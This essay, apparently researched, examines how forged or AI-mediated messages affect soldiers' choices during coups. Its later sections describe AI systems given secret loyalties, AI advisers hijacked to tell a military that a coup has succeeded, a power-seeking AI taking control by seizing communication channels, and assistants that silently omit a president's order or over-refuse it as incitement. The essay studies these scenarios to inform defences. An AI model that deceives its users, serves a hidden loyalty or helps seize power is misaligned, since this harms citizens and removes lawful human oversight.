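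Hitler could not telephone every commander in Germany. He spoke on the radio at about one in the morning, partly, he said, so that people would hear his voice and know he was unhurt, but most listeners had no way to ask him a question.

### How much is a video worth?

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the president is free and a 50% chance that the plotters have killed or captured him. A video then appears in which the president says he is free. How much the video should change the officer's estimate depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely such a video is if the president is free than if he is not.

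Suppose a free president would manage to release a convincing video nine times in ten. If he were dead or a prisoner, one would appear only one time in ten, perhaps because his supporters had found an impersonator or unused footage. When the officer sees such a video, he multiplies his odds that the president is free by the ratio of these two probabilities, 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. Even odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent that the president is free.

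Now suppose the president's supporters can make a convincing fake in an hour, so that a video would appear six times in ten even if he were dead or a prisoner. The ratio drops to 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and the officer ends up only 60 percent confident that the president is alive and free. Even a genuine video that looks as good as before is weaker evidence, because supporters could have faked one like it.

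A second channel can make up most of the loss. A general whom the officer trusts might phone to say he is standing next to the president. If that call is four times as likely when the president is free as when he is not, the likelihood ratios multiply to 6, and the probability that the president is free rises to about 86 percent.

Assuming that the officer starts at 50 percent favors the president, since the officer has probably heard the plotters first. The last column shows an officer who starts at 25 percent.

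| Evidence | Combined ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, when forgery is hard | 9 | 90% | 75% |
| Video, when forgery is cheap | 1.5 | 60% | 33% |
| The same video plus an independent channel | 6 | 86% | 67% |

For the doubtful officer, cheap forgery makes the difference between thinking that the president is probably free and thinking that he probably isn't.

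Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two channels could go wrong independently. Ten television stations showing the same clip add no evidence that it is genuine, although they help make it common knowledge. The general's telephone call adds no evidence either if he has only seen the clip himself.

The officer also has to consider what his colleagues believe. In the example of the ten commanders, suppose those who believe the video stay out of the coup and the rest join it. An officer who is certain the video is genuine, but expects only 40 percent of his colleagues to believe it, would put the coup's chance of success at 0.73 if he joined. He would then have reason to join even though he knows the president is free.

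### Forged surrenders and invented coups

The fake in this example would help the president, but most known forgeries would hurt a leader or spread a false report that he had fallen.

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the news ticker of the TV channel Ukraine 24 and posted messages in President Volodymyr Zelensky's name telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons. A fake video of Zelensky with a similar message appeared the same day, and DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) dates the file to two hours before a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel uploaded it. Zelensky quickly filmed a reply calling the messages a childish provocation, and Ukrainians mocked the quality of the fake. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it. In Russia, though, some commenters guessed that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed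 his mind.

If that guess is right, when a leader denies a fake recording, people who don't trust him may accept both the fake and the denial as real and treat the denial as a retreat.

Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton explained the failure in Fortune (2022): "The deepfake wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast". Later fakes look better, but their audiences have often been small. In August 2026, videos in which two Ukrainian members of parliament seemed to call for surrender drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to NewsGuard research cited in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026).

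False reports of a coup have reached far more people. In May 2025 millions saw posts about a takeover in Ivory Coast that never happened. The BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* (2025) traced the earliest popular post to an activist in Burkina Faso who supports its military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré. He first called on Ivorian soldiers to rise up. An hour later he announced that a coup was under way, with a picture of President Alassane Ouattara over footage of gunfire from the clashes between India and Pakistan. Whether he knew it or not, he was trying to bring about a coup from another country by making people believe it had already begun.

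AI played a secondary part in the false story of a coup in Ivory Coast. The gunfire came from an old clip with a false caption, and AI-made news reports on YouTube added to it. CJID's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* reports that one man in South Africa got more than six million views for his posts. He claimed that the Ivorian government had shut down the internet and every television station, which would have explained why nobody in the country was confirming the story.

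No Ivorian unit seems to have moved. Ouattara chaired a meeting of ministers about housing and solar power on the day the story spread, according to RoundCheck (2025), and two days later he spoke at a prize ceremony. The rumours did frighten people. A management consultant in Abidjan woke up to messages from friends abroad asking whether she was safe, and for a while she thought something had happened. When the BBC contacted the man in South Africa in June, he still insisted that there had been a coup.

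In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used AI to make a video in which reporters in Paris described a takeover by an unnamed colonel. He told the news agency AFP that he mainly wanted to earn money and had made seven euros (Arab News, *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets*, 2025). The video got more than 12 million views, or more than 16 million according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'*.

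The people worried by the video included an African head of state, who wrote to President Emmanuel Macron to ask what was happening in France. Macron's officials asked Facebook to take the video down. Its owner, Meta, refused at first because the video didn't break its rules, and Macron also failed to persuade the company when he contacted it himself. Misbar (2025) reports that three days after Macron heard about the video, it was still online with a small label warning that it might have been digitally created or altered. The teenager deleted it himself about a week after posting it.

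French soldiers had no reason to act on the video, and there is no report that any did. The video's main effect has been on legislation. In July 2026 French ministers cited it in the *Étude d'impact* (2026) for a bill on foreign interference. They want judges to be able to order the urgent removal of false information that threatens the nation's fundamental interests. The ordinary emergency procedure can take several weeks, and a faster one applies only around elections.

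The new procedure may not have covered the teenager's video. It is meant for content spread by inauthentic means, such as automated accounts, and his video seems to have gone viral because people shared it. A judge would also have to act within an hour or two to make much difference during a real coup.

The forgeries in Nigeria in 2026 came closer to the chain of command. In June a fake video purported to show the chief of defence staff, whom some people sharing it misidentified as the chief of army staff. A Defence Headquarters spokesman, quoted in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), called it false and misleading. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Nigerian Military Leadership* describes it as a deepfake that had caused no direct harm.

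In August another video showed the chief of defence staff, General Olufemi Oluyede, making partisan political remarks. Defence Headquarters said the video was AI-generated, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *DHQ raises alarm over AI video linking CDS to politics*. Neither video seems to have led any soldiers to disobey. But an officer who believed the August video might have concluded that the army's leadership was taking sides, and undecided commanders look for signs like that.

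The false coup reports worked best on people far away. The consultant's friends lived overseas, and the head of state who wrote to Macron was in Africa. An officer in Abidjan could check a report of a coup there by calling a colleague or looking out of the window. But in a real coup he might hear gunfire when he called, and a forged video would then fit with what he already knew.

### Doubting a genuine message

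Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon whose video from house arrest did not keep him in power in 2023, had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. His government said little about his health. At the New Year the presidency released a short recorded address in which Bongo looked stiff and hardly blinked, and some of his opponents said it was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and called for an uprising. Loyal forces defeated them within hours.

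Later forensic analyses found no evidence that the video of Bongo's address had been manipulated, though people often say that a deepfake, or a suspected one, set off the coup attempt. The soldiers' leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said that the address had reinforced doubts about whether Bongo could still do his job. That reason did not depend on the video being fake, because a genuine recording of a very sick man would also reinforce those doubts.

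The government's secrecy probably did more harm than any technology. Hardly anyone had seen President Bongo for more than two months, so his recorded two-minute address was nearly the only evidence that he could govern, and it was not enough. A live interview with a journalist the opposition trusted would have been harder to dismiss, if Bongo was well enough to give one.

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the *liar's dividend*, the advantage people gain when the existence of convincing fakes lets them dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Coup plotters could gain this advantage without forging anything. If they persuade officers that anyone can fake a president's message, the ratio in the example falls from 9 to 1.5, even if nobody has ever faked a message from this president.

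*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) provides some evidence on whether such denials work, from survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults about politicians caught in real scandals. Falsely calling the story misinformation helped politicians keep support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched it on video. This is encouraging for a president who appears on television. However, the surveys date from before convincing AI video was common, and the respondents had nothing to lose by being wrong.

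People sometimes take the warnings too far. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a study of tweets about deepfakes in the war in Ukraine, found 85 in which fear of fakes had undermined trust in footage of the fighting. Some of these users no longer trusted any of it. Tweets are poor evidence of what people would do under pressure, but the reaction is understandable. Before the Zelensky video appeared, a Ukrainian government centre had warned that a fake surrender was coming and, as quoted by IFLScience, that such videos were "almost impossible to distinguish from the real ones". The warning prepared people for the fake, but it could equally have made them doubt a genuine address.

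Some rulers may be losing credibility because of AI-made propaganda that favors them. In June 2025, a 25-minute video of a speech by Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, collected 626,000 likes on Facebook. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) reports that experts thought it was probably AI-made. According to Arab News, the Burkinabe junta has also become skilled at AI propaganda, including clips in which Beyoncé and the pope seem to praise Traoré. These fakes may win him admirers, but if he ever has to broadcast from an unknown location during a coup, his officers will know how easily his supporters could have faked the message.

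### How well people and software detect fakes

Listeners are now bad at recognizing synthetic voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine, Rosi and colleagues (2025) played people short recordings of real voices and AI copies of particular people's voices. The listeners judged 62 percent of the real voices and 58 percent of the copies to be human. The impression that a voice is real therefore has a likelihood ratio of 62 / 58, or about 1.07, which would raise the officer's confidence in the example that the voice is real from 50 percent to 52.

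*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people correctly identified an AI voice as artificial about 60 percent of the time. When participants compared a real voice with its AI copy, they thought both belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time. The second result is more worrying for a president, because soldiers who hear him on the radio mostly judge whether the voice sounds like his.

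In both experiments people heard short clips, mostly of strangers. An officer who has served under a general for years may be better at spotting a forged message from him, particularly if he can ask questions. But he may do worse if he is listening at four in the morning over a bad line that hides the forgery's flaws.

Detection software does much better in the laboratory than outside it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detectors on fakes that were circulating online in 2024. Compared with earlier test sets, a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from real recordings fell by 50 percent for open-source video detectors and by 48 percent for audio ones. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

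Detectors may have improved since then, but so have the fakes. Even a good detector could cause trouble in a coup. If it wrongly flags one genuine recording in ten, then one in ten presidents who speak against a coup will have their message labeled fake, and the plotters will publicize the result.

### Signing a recording

A government can attach proof of origin to its genuine recordings instead of looking for signs of forgery in others. A *provenance signature* is cryptographic data that lets a recipient check who issued a recording and whether anyone has altered it. C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, publishes a widely used standard for this, which a president's office could use to sign its recordings.

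1. Before any crisis, the office creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other, and an organization that people already trust issues a certificate saying that the public key belongs to the presidency.
2. When the president records a message, software computes a *hash* of the file, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone changed a single frame.
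3. The software uses the private key to sign the hash, usually together with the time of recording, and attaches the signature and certificate to the file.
4. A recipient's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that it matches the signed one. It also checks that the certificate is valid and that nobody has revoked it.

Without the private key, a forger cannot in practice produce a signature that passes these checks, however convincing the fake is. Most of the problems lie in how signatures are used rather than in the mathematics.

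Signatures get lost because many platforms and messaging apps remove attached data when they process a video, and because filming a screen with a phone creates a new file without a signature. Visible labels are also easy to remove or cover. In October 2025, a video of soldiers storming the Spanish parliament circulated on Facebook, more than forty years after Antonio Tejero actually stormed it. Dirga (2025), in *Video of Spanish coup a case of AI imagination*, found an earlier copy on TikTok with a caption about Peru and the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. Somebody had covered the watermark with emojis.

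A missing signature therefore proves little unless people have learned to expect one. Even then, a leader fleeing plotters may have to use whatever is at hand and send a message without one. In 2016, viewers saw President Erdoğan's call on a telephone in front of a studio camera, and the presidency could not have signed that picture. CNN Türk could have signed its broadcast, which would have proved where the footage came from but not that the man on the telephone was Erdoğan.

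Most soldiers have also never checked a signature. An officer who first sees a small mark on his screen during a coup won't know what it means. Even an officer who recognizes it can't tell whether his colleagues have checked too. A presenter who checks the message on air and explains the result would help more, since everyone watching would know that the others had heard it. Viewers would then be trusting the presenter, much as Remer trusted Hagen.

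The plotters might capture the president's signing key. If they hold the president's office and someone who can use its equipment, they can sign a forged resignation that passes every check. The government could split the key so that, for example, any three of five officials in different places must approve each signature. That makes theft harder, but it could also prevent a president who can reach only two of them from signing a genuine message. Revoking a stolen key requires an authority that everyone still recognizes, and the plotters are disputing who holds that authority. They could also try to revoke the president's key themselves.

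A signature also can't show that the speaker is free. Bongo's video from house arrest in 2023 was genuine, and a signature would have confirmed it.

Signatures are still useful. Suppose that a free president can sign his message four times out of five, and that plotters who have killed or captured him get control of the key one time in five. A valid signature then has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the trusted general on the telephone, and would raise the confidence of the officer in the example from 60 percent back to 86 percent.

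### Could a quick denial be enough?

There is a good case that forgery matters less than people fear. Zelensky answered the fake of him quickly, and Ouattara only had to carry on as normal. Fact-checkers can also be fast. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) had traced a video of damage to the Kerch bridge to Google's AI by 16 November 2026, the date of the supposed drone attack. None of the forgeries described here is known to have moved any military unit.

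Plotters deceived people long before AI. Emmanuel Kotoka bluffed Ghana over the radio in 1966, and the Spanish plotters in 1981 claimed to act in the king's name. A forged video adds less to such a lie than it seems to, because officers inclined to believe the lie may not need a video, and the others will telephone someone to check.

This evidence is limited because every leader in it was free, in office and able to reach the public, and none of them faced a coup at the time. A leader who does face one may be unable to deny a forgery quickly. King Juan Carlos, who had a telephone and a loyal staff, still took almost seven hours to appear on television, and Erdoğan spent part of the night of the coup on an aeroplane. A forged resignation that is believed for two hours could be enough if the undecided commanders choose sides in that time. If the leader does reply, his officers will have to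 compare two videos, whereas in the past showing his face was enough to convince them.

A leader can't deny a forgery that he doesn't know about. A fake on Facebook is public, but plotters could instead phone forty colonels in the president's voice and tell each one privately to stay in barracks. The president and the fact-checkers might not hear of it until morning. Habits such as calling back on a known number would stop most of this, but officers have to learn them beforehand. Remer had no such procedure, so Hagen had to improvise a check, travelling by motorcycle.

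## When AI systems stand between a government and its audience

Suppose soldiers have seized the state television station, and the president, who is still free, records a short video on a phone at half past midnight. In the video, which is genuine, the president tells the country that the men on television don't speak for the army and forbids every soldier to carry out their orders.

When President Erdoğan called CNN Türk in 2016, viewers saw the call more or less as he made it. A message today may pass through an *AI-mediated channel*, in which an AI system selects, summarizes, translates, produces or blocks what the recipient gets. An officer might then get the president's order late, garbled, or not at all.

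### What can happen to a genuine message

The president's staff would probably post the video on social media, where automated systems remove some posts and determine how many people see the rest. Software that detects fakes could easily flag it, because a forger might also show a head of state speaking in bad light from an unknown room. An appeal like Erdoğan's, which asked civilians to go out and face armed soldiers, might also fall under a rule against inciting violence.

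AI systems sometimes misjudge real footage. Full Fact (2026) found that the chatbot Grok had wrongly described a genuine Metropolitan Police video as old footage. A similar answer about the president's video would help the plotters dismiss it, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Platforms also make the opposite mistake, as when Meta left the fake video of a French coup online for days. In a real coup, a forged resignation might spread while the president's reply waited for review.

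A news summary can be accurate and still leave out what soldiers most need. "De Gaulle condemns generals and takes emergency powers" would have been a fair summary of his address in April 1961, but a conscript who read only that wouldn't have known that the president had forbidden him to obey the plotters. A balanced summary might report that the army and the president each claimed control. An undecided commander would learn from it that the outcome was open, which would help the president a little, but he wouldn't learn that the president had given him an order.

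Machine translation could weaken an order by changing a word. A good system is unlikely to translate "must not" as the German *muss nicht*, which means "does not have to", but it might still soften "I forbid" into "I ask". De Gaulle's words gave soldiers legal cover because they were an order.

Small risks add up if a message goes through several of these steps. If each of four steps independently has a 90 percent chance of preserving the order, the chance that all four preserve it is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent.

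### Asking an assistant what is happening

Some officers would ask an AI assistant whether there had been a coup. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, and within hours the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's answer was "That didn't happen", while Perplexity's attributed any sensational claims to misinformation.

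These assistants can search the web, but searching is slow and expensive, so an automated router determines which questions need it. Without a search, the answer comes from training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Perplexity explained that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and used less computing power on it. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly, but that delay would be far too long in a coup.

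A coup is also sudden and improbable news about a head of state, so a router might make the same mistake. The outdated answer, that nothing had happened, would at first favor the government. But an officer who could hear gunfire would stop trusting the assistant, and he might then doubt its correct report of the president's order.

Assistants usually do much better than this. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them for two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from the day's BBC stories, in six languages. Four got more than 90 percent right, and GPT-5 got 85 percent. Companies have since released stronger models, so scores today are probably higher.

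The test was also fairly easy in some ways, because BBC stories are simple for a search system to find and the assistants could choose from a list of answers. Without the list, the best assistants' scores fell by 11 to 13 percent. Over 70 percent of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none. In the first hour of a coup, the president's message might exist in only one or two places, and an assistant that missed them would be unable to report it.

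Every assistant did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to how the assistants searched rather than to poor Hindi, since they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. If a president spoke only in a local language, foreign correspondents' readers might therefore learn what he said before his own soldiers did.

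The wording of a question also affects how accurately an assistant answers. When Suzgun and colleagues put a subtle falsehood in their questions, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent, and the most easily misled assistant accepted the falsehood 64 percent of the time. An officer who has heard only the plotters may well ask why the president resigned, and a good answer would begin by telling him that the president has not resigned.

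Broadcasters who checked whole answers found more problems. EBU (2025), a summary of a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that 45 percent of AI answers about the news had at least one significant issue. In 31 percent the sourcing was seriously wrong or missing, and 20 percent had major errors of fact. It also reports that, on the BBC's own material, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51 to 37 percent since an earlier study.

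Bad sourcing would be especially harmful in a coup, because so much depends on who is speaking. An undecided commander would draw very different conclusions from "the army has taken power" and "a colonel says the army has taken power."

One remedy is to make assistants prefer official sources, which is sensible for questions about tax but risky during a coup. The Open Data Institute recommends this for questions about British public services, after finding that chatbots' answers varied widely. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers forced a presenter on the state broadcaster to read their declaration, and an assistant that always preferred official sources would have repeated it. During a coup, an assistant would do better to report who holds each station and who disputes its claims.

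### Ten private answers

The president could lose even if every assistant answered correctly. Suppose each of the ten commanders in the earlier example privately asks an assistant and learns of the president's order, but thinks only half of his colleagues have heard it. He expects a colleague who has heard to comply with the plotters with probability 0.4, and one who hasn't with probability 0.8, which averages to 0.6 for each colleague. He therefore estimates that the coup has a 0.73 chance of success if he joins, so he joins, and the other nine do the same for the same reason.

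Commanders can all learn of the order from separate AI answers without it becoming common knowledge. The order keeps a commander out of the coup only if he believes that more than three-quarters of his colleagues have heard it. If the commanders had all heard it on the same radio station, each would have used 0.4, put the coup's chance of success at 0.27 and stayed out.

An assistant could help by adding that four television channels had been repeating the message since one o'clock. An officer would then learn something about what his colleagues might have heard, as well as about the president. He still couldn't be sure that their assistants had told them the same thing. Suzgun and colleagues found that different assistants draw on quite different sources for the same events.

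Private answers might create something like common knowledge if almost every officer used the same assistant and knew that the others did. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes a scenario in which most people in a military rely on the most capable AI adviser. Plotters gain control of it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. They would again be "making a fact", but through thousands of simultaneous conversations instead of a radio announcement.

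### Many stations, few providers

The Turkish plotters failed partly because they had too many private channels to silence. Suppose ten outlets operate independently and plotters have an even chance of silencing each one. The probability of silencing all ten is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If all ten depend on one AI provider to reach their audience, and the plotters have an even chance of controlling that provider, the probability rises to one-half. With two independent providers, it is one-quarter.

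News outlets do not yet depend that heavily on AI companies, since a television station can broadcast without their help. But *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found that a small number of outlets received most of the citations in AI search results from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. A small station like the one in Peru that nobody thought worth bribing might never appear in an answer. AI is also helping to write the news. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit in which about 9 percent of new articles in American newspapers were at least partly AI-generated, most often in small local papers.

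The providers fail at different times, which offers some protection. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google did not get the news about Maduro wrong. An officer who checked ChatGPT against either of them would at least have seen that they disagreed.

### When soldiers are machines

AI systems could also receive the orders. Davidson and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons and robots might one day replace enough soldiers for one person to carry out a coup without human help. They assume that AI surpasses human experts and that armies have deployed it widely.

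The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse an order, as many conscripts did in Algeria, but developers could train machines to obey a single leader. Competition between countries may push armies to deploy such machines quickly. A head of state can then argue that the machines should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that drones have never had to check whether an order is legal, so people may see obedient machines as continuing an old practice. Developers might also give the machines a *secret loyalty*, so that they appear to serve the state but act for someone else.

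When the interviewer suggests that a coup would be harder if the machines had varied loyalties, Davidson replies that controlling 10 percent of them could be enough if the other 90 percent "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis.

Small groups of human soldiers have carried out coups before. Davidson and colleagues mention that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and that only ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The plotters Edward Luttwak describes also mainly want the rest of the army to wait. In Algiers, the generals were hurt when other people's pilots, drivers and clerks did nothing, because they needed their help. A loyal tenth with its own transport and supplies would not depend on anyone who stayed idle.

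Designing military AI to do nothing when it is unsure may be a mistake. That default favors whoever moves first, even though it looks cautious. A plotter who controlled a tenth of the machines would face a very different situation if even a fifth of all the machines were ready to defend the lawful government.

A rival broadcast might also affect AI systems differently from human officers. In Algeria, some officers obeyed de Gaulle and others waited. Copies of one AI system would probably all respond to the same message in the same way, so there might be no undecided commanders to win over. A single order, whether genuine or forged, could make the whole force change sides at once.

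### What would correspond to de Gaulle's prohibition?

An order like de Gaulle's would work on machines only if someone had decided beforehand whose orders they should accept, how they should verify those orders, and what they should do when two orders conflict.

Making AI systems obey the president would help against a coup by generals, but not when the president is the one seizing power. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, commanders sent troops to the National Assembly, but many soldiers were reluctant to use force, and the members voted the decree down. AI systems that simply obeyed the president might have stopped the vote. Davidson and colleagues discuss several other rules, and each works better in some crises than in others.

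| Rule for military AI | If officers try to remove the president | If the president seizes extra powers |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the president | It opposes the coup if the president's order arrives | It helps the president |
| Refuse illegal orders | It refuses the plotters if it can tell who is lawful | It refuses if the law is clear |
| Never fire on the country's own citizens | Human soldiers decide the outcome | Human soldiers decide the outcome |
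| Act only if several officials approve | It may be unable to act if plotters hold some of them | The president can't use it alone |

The ban on firing at citizens is probably the simplest to check. Davidson and colleagues present it as a speculative idea, and their version would still let autonomous weapons fight other AI systems inside the country. That exception is sensible because, without it, if a disloyal tenth of the machines ignored the ban, the rest could not fight them.

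Verifying an order is partly a technical problem. A signature can prove that the order came from the president's key, but not that the president was free when he gave it. An AI system would also need to know what was happening around it. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than people by default and to be easier to fool, because someone can feed them false information about recent events. Major Remer obeyed the plotters in 1944 until a friend went to find out what had happened. An AI system that received its news and its orders from the same headquarters would have no independent way to check them.

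It is harder still to say what an AI system should do when two people both claim to be in command. Developers could train it to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but those people might have intentions that nobody else knows about. It could defer to a court or committee, but the committee could stage a coup. It could interpret the rules for itself, but someone might find a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Davidson and colleagues see problems with all these methods and recommend testing the systems on a huge number of unusual cases before deployment.

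The 1981 coup attempt in Spain would make a good test for an AI system. A general declared an emergency and said the king supported him. The cabinet was captive, and the king denied by telephone that he supported the general. In that situation, an AI system should not take part in the coup, and it should accept a lawful order to help stop it.

### An inference about control of channels

Coup plotters can make up for a lack of force by controlling what soldiers believe about one another, as Emmanuel Kotoka did over the radio in Ghana. A small group using AI, or a power-seeking AI (a system that tries to gain control nobody meant to give it), could likewise benefit as much from controlling communication channels as from superior ability. This is an inference from human coups and may not apply to AI.

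If an AI system could help a coup succeed by leaving the president's order out of its answers, a takeover might require less advanced AI than people usually assume. Most of the routes that Davidson and colleagues describe need AI that is better than the top human experts at tasks such as hacking or designing weapons. Omitting the order requires far less skill, once someone controls the system. The omission is also hard to notice. When soldiers forced CNN Türk off the air, viewers saw an empty studio, but someone whose assistant left out the order would see an ordinary answer.

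Coup plotters in Turkey and Benin held state television and still failed, because hardly anyone whose support mattered accepted their authority. An AI system that announced its own takeover would presumably do even worse. It would be more dangerous if it spoke in the name of someone soldiers already obeyed, or if that person were using it.

People can also still listen to the radio, officers can telephone one another, and messengers can travel in person, as Remer's friend did by motorcycle. According to the survey that the EBU cites, only 7 percent of people who follow the news online used AI assistants for it in 2025, but the figure was 15 percent among those under 25, the age of many conscripts. For now, an AI provider that withheld a president's message would keep it from only a minority, but that minority will grow as more people rely on assistants.

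AI can help a lawful government too. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results fared worse. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes one of the 30 questions, which asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the error. But journalists had had weeks to correct that story, and nobody will have corrected the plotters' announcement five minutes after it airs.

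An assistant could explain a president's order to thousands of soldiers at one in the morning, in their own languages, and answer their questions, which no press office could do. This might have helped in Turkey, where many conscripts had left barracks believing they were on an exercise.

### Several suppliers, rules and independent channels

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalties would not be enough to carry out a coup. They point out that this fails if all the suppliers build their products with AI from the same developer. Ten news outlets that use one company's model to translate and summarize likewise share a weakness. Buying from several suppliers costs more, and the systems will sometimes disagree, but during a coup disagreement would be a useful warning.

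Governments can also switch suppliers more easily before a crisis. In Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute advises governments not to lock themselves into long contracts. Simperl is concerned about price and quality, but a government that can change suppliers is also less exposed if one becomes untrustworthy.

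Rules against helping with coups could go into a *model spec*, a document that describes how an AI system should behave and that developers use in training. Davidson and colleagues also want such rules in government contracts, because a leader can't rewrite a contract alone. They also say that systems should never subtly mislead the people they talk to, and that users should be able to read the spec. The rule against misleading people is the more useful one for a rival broadcast, because a system can follow it without deciding who the lawful president is. The system only has to report accurately what each side has announced, including any order to soldiers.

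If an AI system refuses to handle anything that looks like a call to armed resistance, it might block de Gaulle's order to use "all means" while passing on Zeller's calm announcement that the army was in control. Developers should therefore test whether the system lets the lawful government's message through, as well as whether it refuses to help plotters.

Outsiders can check some of how AI assistants report the news. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that European broadcasters want regulators to enforce existing laws on media and digital services, and want ongoing independent monitoring of assistants. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes one such monitoring project, in which staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were mostly reliable but sometimes presented outdated information as current. Regular tests can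 expose recurring errors like these, but they are much less likely to catch a system that behaves normally until the night of a coup.

Independent channels have the best record as a safeguard, since a foreign radio station carried de Gaulle's message and a private television channel carried Erdoğan's. A government could keep a radio network that works without the internet or any AI provider, and tell every barracks in advance where to tune if the usual stations go silent. Plotters could try to seize that network too, so it would need several transmitters under different commanders. Soldiers would need to practise using it together, so that each unit knew the others would be listening.
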